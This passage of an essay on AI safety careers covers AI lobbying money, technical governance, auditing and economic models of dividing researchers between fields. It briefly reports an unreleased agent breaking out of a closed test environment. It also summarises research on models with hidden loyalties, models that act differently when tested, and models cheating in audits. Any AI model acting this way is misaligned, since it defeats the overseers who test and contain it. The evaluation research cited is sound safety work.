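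Green-Lowe's count of 55.75 full-time advocates is a rough estimate of the other side's size. If each of the 3,500 lobbyists spent a tenth of the year on AI, they would equal 350 full-time lobbyists, and the advocates would make up about 14% of the combined total. The tenth is a guess, and many of those lobbyists want things that have little to do with safety, so ten against forty is at best the right order of magnitude.

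The companies and their investors also pay for election campaigns through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, with the money coming from two rival networks.

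Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election.

Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic itself gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Sledge describes the recipient as a nonprofit and says Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a donation that covers a group's other costs frees other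 donors' money for campaigns. Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting a candidate for Congress.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That total includes donors on both sides, so it can't be used as the larger side's effort in the contest model. It also shows how much the smaller side depends on one AI company, Anthropic. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, suspects that companies like regulation because it hinders their competitors. Even if he is wrong about Anthropic, advocates who rely on its money will find it hard to push for rules it opposes.

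### Models that only the companies have

The second row of the table assumes that everyone uses equally good AI, but AI companies have models they haven't released. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI agent that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from what was supposed to be a closed test environment. It isn't publicly known whether any company has used such a model for lobbying.

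Suppose a released model multiplies an advocate's work by ten and an unreleased one by twenty. If everyone on the larger side had the unreleased one, the smaller side's share would fall from 20% to 100 ÷ 900, or 11%. But trade associations and chip companies mostly use the same models as everyone else. If only ten of the forty lobbyists worked for companies with unreleased models, the smaller side's share would be 100 ÷ 600, or nearly 17%. Anthropic could also use its own unreleased models to argue for safeguards, though this wouldn't help a group that wanted stricter rules than Anthropic does.

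A better model also adds little to some tasks. Released models can already track bills, and a committee chair who distrusts a company won't trust it more because its agent is smarter. AI companies may have a more ordinary advantage in price, since they pay only what it costs to run their own models while a nonprofit pays the retail price. For now, an opponent's larger budget is probably a bigger problem for small groups than its unreleased models. That could change if companies stopped selling their best systems, as Ajeya Cotra fears they might.

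### What the money bought in 2026

The contest model leaves out public opinion, which mattered a great deal in the midterms. The most expensive fight between the two networks was the June primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Bores lost despite having about 65% of the networks' spending on his side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting an opponent of regulation into the seat.

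In November, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats win. If it also meant that the industry's support hurt candidates, more effort could have reduced the industry's influence, which can't happen in the model.

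These races are still a poor test of what money can do. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on safe seats provides little evidence about whether money wins votes. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Donors may back a likely winner to gain goodwill after the election, and the results can't show whether they got it.

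The advertisements funded by AI super PACs weren't always about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The larger side may also decide to spend less than it can afford. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Greg Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

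In the model, a sound argument also carries no more weight than a bad one. If an official used AI to check each lobbyist's figures, a small group with good evidence could gain more than its share of influence. Such checks would help less in disputes about values.

Public anger over data centres may not help advocates much with the details of AI safety law. A voter who doesn't want a data centre next door probably has no opinion on how much revenue should make a company a "large developer". Few people were watching when the governor's office and the companies negotiated that figure in SB 53, and in such negotiations staff and money matter more than public anger.

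## Evaluations, compute accounting and standards drafting

Once negotiators settle on a threshold for a law like SB 53, someone has to measure whether a company is over it. This measurement is part of technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. The paper excludes work that aims directly at making AI systems safer, which belongs to safety and alignment research.

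The two fields therefore differ in purpose more than in method. Using a test for deception is alignment research when a developer does it to fix its model, and governance when a regulator does it to decide whether the developer has broken a rule. AI can write and run the test equally well in both cases, but the regulator also has to consider whether the developer is telling the truth. If governance resists automation because of its purpose, the difference should show up in work like this.

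The field ranges from checking what a data centre's chips are computing to turning legal requirements into engineering ones. Reuel and colleagues warn that many of the tools they describe are speculative. Later work tries to automate more of these tasks. For example, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes algorithms to keep AI systems in line with the law.

### Evaluations

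An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that automates most of the steps.

1. A person chooses a behaviour to measure, describes it precisely and checks a few sample tests.
2. An AI agent writes scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour.
3. An agent runs each scenario on the target model, playing the user and making up the responses of any software the model calls.
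4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model call produces a report on the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues made evaluations of four behaviours this way, including sabotage and self-preservation, for 16 models. The work took a few days.

The researchers also tested whether the scores were valid. They instructed models to show ten odd traits, and the tool distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. Scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. That is a small sample, and the researchers had refined their instructions partly by looking at that model's mistakes.

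The person in charge of an evaluation still has to justify choices such as which model runs the conversations. For one trait, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about six points when Opus 4.1 ran them and about one point when GPT-5 did. Someone who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely present.

Machine-written test questions are mostly sound. Two human raters found fatal flaws in 5 of 146 questions in *BenchBench* (2026), and the two experts in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) rated machine-written tasks and marking guides highly.

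AI can also make tests harder. In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had agents write science problems and revise any that other agents solved too easily. Ten models averaged 79.8% on a human-made test in computational biology, 74.1% on one by GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.4% on one by Claude Opus 4.8. The machine-made tests also got higher marks for quality, but the judges were the two models that had written them. Opus 4.8 scored 50.7% on its own biology test, but its successor, Opus 5, soon scored 72.7%. If tests need replacing every few months, automation may be the only practical way to do it.

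A good score on an automated test can be misleading. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), existing auditor models either refuse to play a malicious user or do it badly, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator look for them. Its success varied greatly with how they had trained the models. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compared transcripts of automated audits with real use. The audits scored 4.6% on their measure of realism, and 32.8% when the auditor had real code and instructions. The tested models cheated about as often either way, which is mildly reassuring.

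So a model can write, run and provisionally mark an evaluation, and suggest risks to test for. But a person has to take responsibility for any risks left out and for deciding that a clean result is good enough. That decision takes the same hard-to-check judgement that slows the automation of alignment research. What AI can do in technical research is therefore quite a good guide to what it can do in evaluations, and governance mainly adds the need for someone to take responsibility.

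### Compute accounting

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, while SB 53's threshold is 10^26. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

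Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over both thresholds.

Real cases are more complicated. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction should go into the formula. SB 53 also counts compute from later training, such as reinforcement learning. But an agent with access to the company's logs could find all the training runs and add up their compute, since this is ordinary bookkeeping and AI is well suited to it.

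Now suppose the company wants to avoid SB 53 and reports only 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. A regulator could check this against the hardware, but that total depends on how hard the chips were working. If the company used 40,000 chips for 87 days, and each can do 10^15 operations a second, they would have done 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% of full speed and 9 × 10^25 at 30%. The company can therefore make its false records consistent by claiming 30%.

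A better model can't fix this by redoing the arithmetic. It could search the detailed logs for contradictions, and months of logs are harder to fake than one number, but the company's own agents could help fake them. To get the truth from an unwilling company, a regulator may need the power to enter a data centre, question engineers and punish those who lie. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* says that regulated firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data, and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account.

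Better technology could replace some inspections. Reuel and colleagues' list of the field's open problems includes verifying where a chip is and what it has been computing. If researchers solved these two problems, regulators would depend less on a company's word. The same monitoring could let a government spy on people who use the chips legitimately, so someone would still have to decide who may see the data.

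Thresholds need revising as well. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when researchers proposed that threshold in 2023, and that the cost keeps falling. Newer training methods have also weakened the link between training compute and ability. A model can list the companies that each possible threshold would cover. But moving the threshold changes who has to obey the law, so companies will lobby over it as they did over SB 53's revenue figure.

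### Standards drafting

Technical standards set out agreed ways to do something, such as testing a model or documenting its training data. Standards bodies usually write them by consensus among interested experts, which can take a long time. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a pilot project to speed this up with "zero drafts", thorough proposals that a standards body can use as a starting point.

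NIST publishes a concept paper, collects comments, then writes a draft and revises it through further rounds of comment. It released its first full public draft, on documentation for AI models and datasets, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. A second document, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline.

The first draft therefore took about sixteen months, and the formal process only begins once it is done. NIST expects that standards bodies will probably change the text. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, leaves open whether the pilot will make standards any faster.

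NIST's description of the project doesn't mention using AI to write drafts, but a current model could produce a competent one in an afternoon. It could also sort the comments, as Britain's Consult tool does. That would save staff time, but the comment rounds would still take months, because NIST wants to hear from people who don't usually help write standards.

Consensus is harder to automate. The documentation draft separates the fields that developers should fill in from those that are optional. A model can suggest which group "sources of training data" belongs in, but a company that faces copyright lawsuits will want it to be optional, and its representative on the committee won't give way because of a well-written paragraph. AI mediation might find wording that both sides can accept, such as broad categories of source instead of names, but the representative would still have to commit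 her company to it.

Standards drafting looks more like the bargaining over SB 53 than like running a benchmark, although its subject is just as technical. Compute accounting falls in between because its calculations are easy to automate but its inspections are not. Whether work is technical is a good guide to how easily it can be automated only where the people involved have no reason to mislead or obstruct one another.

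### Rules that become cheap to follow

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will also do much of the work of regulatory compliance, such as running required tests, writing transparency reports and reporting incidents to regulators. They say they usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, but both think cheaper compliance should change that debate.

Suppose a testing rule would prevent $25 million of harm a year and apply to 40 companies. If the tests cost each company $1 million, the rule costs $40 million, more than the harm it prevents. If AI cuts the cost per company to $300,000, the total falls to $12 million and the rule becomes worth having, even though the danger is the same.

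A legislature that expects costs to fall could pass a rule now but delay when it takes effect. O'Keefe and Frazier call this an "automatability trigger". In their example, a law would penalise the unauthorised export of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would have to be available to every firm for at most $10,000 per test, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%.

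Even at that accuracy, people would need to verify the tool's warnings. If the tool checked 1,000 models and 10 were dangerous, it could wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990, so about half of its warnings would be false. The sample law also requires the tool to produce a summary for human review.

The trigger could come too late. AI might learn to help with pathogens before anyone builds a cheap and accurate test for that ability, and the law would have no effect in the meantime. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk, and say a trigger's appeal depends on whether policymakers are more afraid of regulating too early or too late.

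Some compliance costs won't fall much. AI can't guard a data centre, some safety tests need human testers, and no software can shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a company releases a model's parameters. Paul Ohm expects the remaining costs to be smaller than O'Keefe and Frazier do. He argues in the Network Law Review that the EU's AI Act mostly requires work that language models and agents can automate.

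If they are right about the general direction, companies will need fewer compliance staff for each rule, but more rules will be worth passing. Legislators would have to negotiate those rules, and agencies would have to decide which compliance tools to trust. Automating compliance could therefore increase demand for some other governance work, much as cheaper research made Andy Hall want more researchers.

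### When a company's model checks the company

When compliance takes less effort, it also becomes more tempting to let a developer's AI certify the developer. Anthropic has used Petri, a tool that explores a model's behaviour more broadly than Bloom, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One model plays out scenarios with the new Claude, and another scores the transcripts. In the published Bloom results, a Claude model tested and scored all 16 models, some of which were also Claude models.

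A model acting as a judge may favour its own answers or those of its model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model judging answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and removing the scoring guide didn't weaken the effect. All four judges in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) favoured their own model family, though GPT-5's preference was much weaker. But *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of this kind. Some of the preference may be deserved, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that simple comparisons can confuse bias with better answers.

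How much this matters for safety audits is unclear, because two of these studies measured which answers judges preferred, not whether the judges overlooked misbehaviour. In an encouraging result from Bloom, Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it had more time to reason about a choice in which one option was tied to the model, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge.

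A company can deal with family bias by using a competitor's model as the judge, but it still has a conflict of interest. It chooses which behaviours to test, which settings to use and which results to publish, and it loses money if a bad result delays a release.

Anthropic handed development of its AI test tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic said this would help people see the results as neutral. An independent developer does make it harder to suspect that someone has tuned the tool to flatter Claude, but who runs the test matters more. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Its results are more credible than a company's own, even though the software is the same, because its staff don't work for the company.

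### The outside auditors

On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed to set up their own safety team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the same date.

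The White House wanted these companies to bring in an outsider even though at least some of them could already test their models with AI at very little cost. This is good evidence of demand for someone who can be held accountable for the result. Unlike a judge model, an audit firm can lose its reputation or face a lawsuit if it approves a dangerous model.

The demand may not be very strong, though. The pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which sets out how such audits might work, has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay. An auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason not to look too hard, and in that respect it may be little more independent than the company's own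 model.

The number of jobs is probably small as well. AI agents could do most of the testing while one partner at the audit firm signs the report. She would need colleagues who could tell whether the agents had missed a hidden behaviour, or whether the company's compute records were suspiciously neat. Former alignment researchers would be well qualified for that. But if each audit employed 20 such people, the six companies would create only 120 jobs. A law requiring audits could create many more, and would give auditors a right to see records that a company would rather withhold. California's legislators had an audit requirement in SB 53 but dropped it in negotiations.

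## How to divide human effort when AI does part of the work

Outside audits may need people for a long time, but 120 jobs don't justify hundreds of researchers changing fields. The case for moving to governance holds only if people contribute more wherever AI does less. That depends on how AI changes each person's output and how much the two fields rely on each other.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose a small group has two members, Asha and Ben. In a year, Asha can produce 10 research results or hold 5 useful briefings for officials, while Ben can produce 2 results or hold 4 briefings. Asha is better at both, which economists call an absolute advantage. But she gives up two results for each briefing she holds, while Ben gives up only half a result, so Ben has the comparative advantage in briefings. If Asha does research and Ben briefs officials, the group gets 10 results and 4 briefings.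 If they swap, it gets one more briefing but eight fewer results.

An AI system that could produce 1,000 results or hold 100 briefings a year would be 100 times as productive as Asha in research and 20 times as productive in briefings. If the group has only one such system and wants it to do some of each, Asha should switch to briefings. Her 5 briefings would free 5% of the system's year, while her 10 results would free only 1%.

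The case for governance therefore depends on AI having a smaller lead over people there than in research, not on AI being bad at governance. If the system could hold 1,000 briefings but produce only 100 results, Asha should stay in research.

Comparative advantage has limits as career advice. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* recommends it for people who coordinate closely to fill a limited number of posts, and recommends that everyone else do whatever has the most impact at the margin. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* adds that people need to know how much demand there is for each kind of work. For example, if officials had time for only four briefings, Ben could hold all four, so any further briefings from Asha would be worth nothing.

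### A hundred people in two fields

A simple model takes demand into account. Suppose 100 equally able people divide themselves between technical research and governance, and each produces one unit of work. Let the value of the whole effort be √(T × G), where T is the technical output and G is the governance output, so that neither kind of work has value without the other. The best split is 50/50, which gives a value of 50.

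Suppose AI then adds the equivalent of 100 workers to technical research and none to governance. If nobody moves, T is 150, G is 50 and the value is about 87. If all 50 researchers move to governance, T and G are both 100 and the value rises to 100, the highest possible. But if AI also adds the equivalent of 100 workers to governance, the best split of people returns to 50/50, even though AI now does most of the work in both fields.

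AI might triple what each technical researcher produces instead of adding workers. At a 50/50 split, technical output (T) is again 150 and governance output (G) is again 50. But each researcher who leaves technical work now reduces T by three units instead of one, so the best split stays at 50/50. In both cases, AI accounts for two-thirds of technical output before anyone moves, so we can't tell from that share alone whether all fifty technical researchers should leave or none should.

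The best division of people also depends on how much the two fields rely on each other. Suppose every safety test needs a rule that requires it and every rule needs a test, so value equals the smaller of technical output (T) and governance output (G). Once AI triples each technical researcher's output, 25 researchers produce 75 units, which matches the output of 75 people in governance. If each kind of work is instead useful alone, value is T + G, and everyone should do technical research because each person produces three units there and one in governance.

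| What AI does | Best split if value is √(T × G) | If value is the smaller of T and G | If value is T + G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 100 workers to technical research | 0 technical, 100 governance | 0 technical, 100 governance | Any split |
| Adds 100 workers to each field | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | Any split |
| Triples each technical researcher's output | 50 and 50 | 25 technical, 75 governance | 100 technical, 0 governance |

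Economists describe the range between these formulas with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 for the formula that takes the smaller of T and G, 1 for √(T × G), and infinite for T + G. In the standard version of the model, the best ratio of technical to governance workers after the tripling is 3^(σ−1). If σ is 0.5, about 37 people should do technical research and 63 should do governance, so 13 of the original 50 technical researchers should move to governance.

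For now, AI seems to do more to increase technical researchers' output than to replace them. Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, but people still take part in all the work the company measured, and agents that ran whole projects alone did badly. The effect varies from person to person, though. If Africa is right about the growing returns to good judgement, AI will increase the output of a researcher who chooses the right questions and replace an engineer who carries out other people's ideas. In that case, the engineer has a much stronger reason to leave technical research than the researcher does.

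Nobody has measured σ for AI safety. A law like SB 53 needs people who can measure computing power, and a common limit on frontier models needs agreed ways to monitor them. This suggests that the two fields depend heavily on each other, but a company can adopt a safer training method without any law. σ therefore seems likely to be somewhat below 1, which would justify a moderate shift towards governance. The 50/50 starting point is also only an assumption. If governance already has too few people, as Geoffrey Irving thinks governments do, some researchers should move into it however much of the work AI automates.

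### Jobs in which one bad task spoils the rest

AI can multiply a researcher's output by taking over part of her job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the mathematics. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours she spends on it. Her output is (ah/n)^n. If AI takes over k of the tasks and does each at quality θ, output becomes:

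θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

Suppose a researcher divides a 40-hour week among choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1. Her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over the code and the experiments at a quality of only 0.8. She spends 20 hours on each of the other two tasks and does them at a quality of 2, so output rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56. (Twice the time rarely gives twice the quality, so the real gain would be smaller.)

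The effects of hidden mistakes also multiply. If errors reduce the true quality of the code and experiments to 0.3, her output is 0.36, well below what she produced without AI, though her team may believe it is 2.56.

The same reasoning applies to a government-affairs lead who lets AI track bills and spends the hours saved in meetings, so it doesn't favour either field, but it is a reason not to rank jobs by their average exposure to AI. Gans and Goldfarb argue that the usual exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

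Automating a task can also have less effect than expected, because workers may keep doing it themselves for the practice. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, describes jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. For example, researchers may get worse at interpreting experiments if they never run any, and lobbyists may get worse at negotiating over bills if they never read them.

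### Higher output and the number of jobs

A more productive worker isn't always in greater demand. Imas gives the example of a calculator firm whose ten workers each become ten times as productive. If customers don't want any more calculators, the firm needs only one worker. If cheaper calculators sell in much larger numbers, it may hire more. Officials with a fixed amount of time to read memos are like the customers who don't want more calculators. A company that needs to know whether its next model is safe, however, could probably use many more good experiments than it gets. This difference is a reason to prefer technical research to policy analysis.

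Automation can also change who is able to do a job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%. According to Gans's account of their theory in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the outcome depends on whether the machine takes the expert tasks or the simpler ones. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which fewer people could do. When a job loses its hardest tasks, more people can do it and it pays less.

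If AI takes over the engineering that keeps many people out of alignment research, more people will be able to do the remaining work, and each will be easier to replace. Lobbying will be harder to enter if AI takes over bill tracking but leaves the negotiating to people.

Rules that reserve work for people may not help newcomers much. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that protecting a set of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role beneath it. Accounting may be an example. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, US government forecasters expect the number of accountants and auditors, who sign audits and carry legal responsibility for them, to grow by 5% through 2034, and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6%. Similarly, the rule that only senators may vote may do little to protect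 their aides' jobs.

### The last 1% of the work

The value of human work on a bottleneck can change abruptly when AI learns to do it. Benjamin Todd writes in 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* that "the difference between 100% and 99% automation is enormous." He bases this on two runs of Epoch AI's economic model. In the first, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold until about 2037 and then crash to zero. In the second, people remain necessary for 1% of tasks, and wages keep rising.

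Todd compares the second run to the history of farming. Almost everyone once farmed, but in rich countries only a couple of per cent do now, and incomes are around 100 times higher. People moved into work that machines couldn't do.

The model is a weak guide to politics. According to *GATE* (2025), the paper that introduced it, the model represents how well human and AI labour complement each other with a single fixed number. It also leaves out regulations that might reserve some jobs, such as those of judges, for people. Governance jobs depend on such rules more than most. Finally, the model predicts wages, which measure what employers will pay, not how much someone reduces the risks of AI.

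Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens when AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand or become extremely valuable for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

People would not keep any essential task to themselves for long, though comparative advantage might lead us to expect that they always would. The output of a task done only by people would stay nearly fixed while everything else grew, so it would soon be worth putting computing power into that task too. From then on, people's work adds to what computers produce instead of multiplying it, and is worth the computing power it saves, as Asha's briefings were.

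In the allocation model, where people work would then matter little. If AI adds 1,000 workers to technical research and 900 to governance, the best plan still sends all 100 people to governance, for a value of 1,000, but an even split gives about 999. So advice on changing fields matters most before AI reaches that point.

Restrepo's theory also implies that work can stay human without being valuable. In his model, supplementary tasks are those an economy can keep growing without doing more of. Some of them stay with people because human wages are too low to justify using computing power instead. He suggests that judicial work may be supplementary. If so, judges could all be human for a century without any need for more of them.

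Restrepo's conclusions assume that computing power keeps growing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if it stops growing, people could keep an essential physical task indefinitely, provided that replacing them would take more computing power than will ever exist. Restrepo also assumes that enough computing power can make up for a missing "human touch". That is plausible for much of persuasion, but not for casting votes, which requires holding a seat.

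### When to move

Todd uses bank clerks as an example of a job that gained from automation before it declined. After cash machines arrived, the number of clerks per American branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of clerks rose for two decades. The total fell only after customers began to bank online.

Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that people in AI research shouldn't leave too early, because they would miss the period when the remaining human work becomes more valuable. He reports that software engineers already say they are busier than before because their agents write more code than they can review. He expects skills close to AI development to gain value until AI can do nearly everything. His view directly conflicts with the advice to leave technical research before AI automates it.

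The time needed to retrain is another reason to hesitate. Suppose a researcher adds one unit of value a month now and would add 1.5 in governance after retraining. The table shows her total contribution if human work in both fields stays useful for about 15 months, until OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, or for three years.

| Time left | Stay in research | Move after 3 months' retraining | Move after 12 months' retraining |
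|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 15 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 36 months | 36 | 49.5 | 36 |

Moving is worthwhile in both cases if she can do it quickly, but if she has to retrain for a year, she at best breaks even. If her research triples in value because it has become the bottleneck, staying is better in every case.

Todd thinks many people can start working on AI risks within about three months by taking a short course, talking to people in the field, applying for jobs and fellowships, and completing a project to show employers. He warns that many of the jobs are very competitive. Three months may be enough to get a job as a policy researcher, but earning a committee chair's trust takes longer.

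Experience matters more if AI develops slowly. Todd considers three possibilities: an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, one in the early 2030s, or a plateau that could last for decades. He guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. A student might therefore prepare for the early 2030s and accept the risk of being too late. An established researcher has less to gain from starting again and can concentrate on the next few years. The main exception is governance work with long lead times, which Cotra argues has to start early.

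### Personal fit

In the allocation model, everyone is equally good at research and governance, which isn't true of real people. If AI has added 100 workers to technical research and nobody has moved yet, one more unit of governance work is worth three times as much as one more unit of research, so a researcher should move even if she would be only 40% as productive in governance. After 25 people have moved, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and she should move only if she would be at least 60% as productive. The last person to move should be equally good at both. The researchers who would lose the least productivity by changing fields should therefore go first, and those who would be bad at politics should stay.

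If AI has tripled each researcher's output instead, nobody should leave the 50/50 split unless she would be better at governance than at research.

Todd advises people to start with what a skill is worth now and only then consider how AI will change that value. He wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, even though plumbing is harder to automate, because plumbers' pay could take a long time to catch up with consultants'. Likewise, a forecast about automation isn't enough reason for a researcher who is exceptionally good at finding flaws in safety tests to become an average lobbyist.

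She may be able to use both sets of skills. Todd cites research by the economist David Deming, who found that jobs requiring both technical and social skills grew fastest. Todd also sees a huge need for people who understand AI and can work in policy. Advising a legislature on evaluations would take less retraining than lobbying and would use more of what she already knows.

### When political work backfires

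The most serious objection to moving people into governance is that an extra person in politics may do harm, while every calculation so far assumes that she adds something. A careless advocate can turn a sympathetic official against a bill, damage other groups' credibility by exaggerating a risk, or force a vote that the bill loses. Opponents can also use her mistakes against people who had no part in them.

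Suppose that nine out of ten newcomers to governance each add one unit of work and the tenth destroys 14 units of other people's work. Every ten newcomers then reduce governance work (G) by 5. If AI has added 100 workers to technical research and all fifty human researchers move to governance, G falls from 50 to 25 and technical work (T) falls from 150 to 100. The total value is then 50, the same as before AI helped. If the fifty had stayed in technical research, it would have been 87.

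These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often advocacy backfires. But people who move into political work because of a forecast about automation will tend to be new to politics and have little of the tacit knowledge that helps experienced lobbyists avoid such mistakes. AI could make the mistakes larger, because an advocate whose agents can write to every state legislator in an afternoon can send all of them a bad argument before a colleague has time to object.

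Technical research can also do harm. Todd warns that work on frontier AI may speed up its development without making society better prepared, and a flawed safety test can lead a company to release a dangerous model. But researchers can repeat an experiment if they doubt its result, whereas an advocate who loses an ally or a vote may have to wait years for another chance.

The risk of doing harm is lower in some governance jobs than in others. A researcher who checks the technical claims in a colleague's testimony is unlikely to set back a bill, and may stop someone else from doing so. Someone who negotiates for a whole coalition can do far more good or harm. A newcomer therefore has a strong reason to check claims before moving on to negotiation, even if AI is likely to automate the checking sooner.
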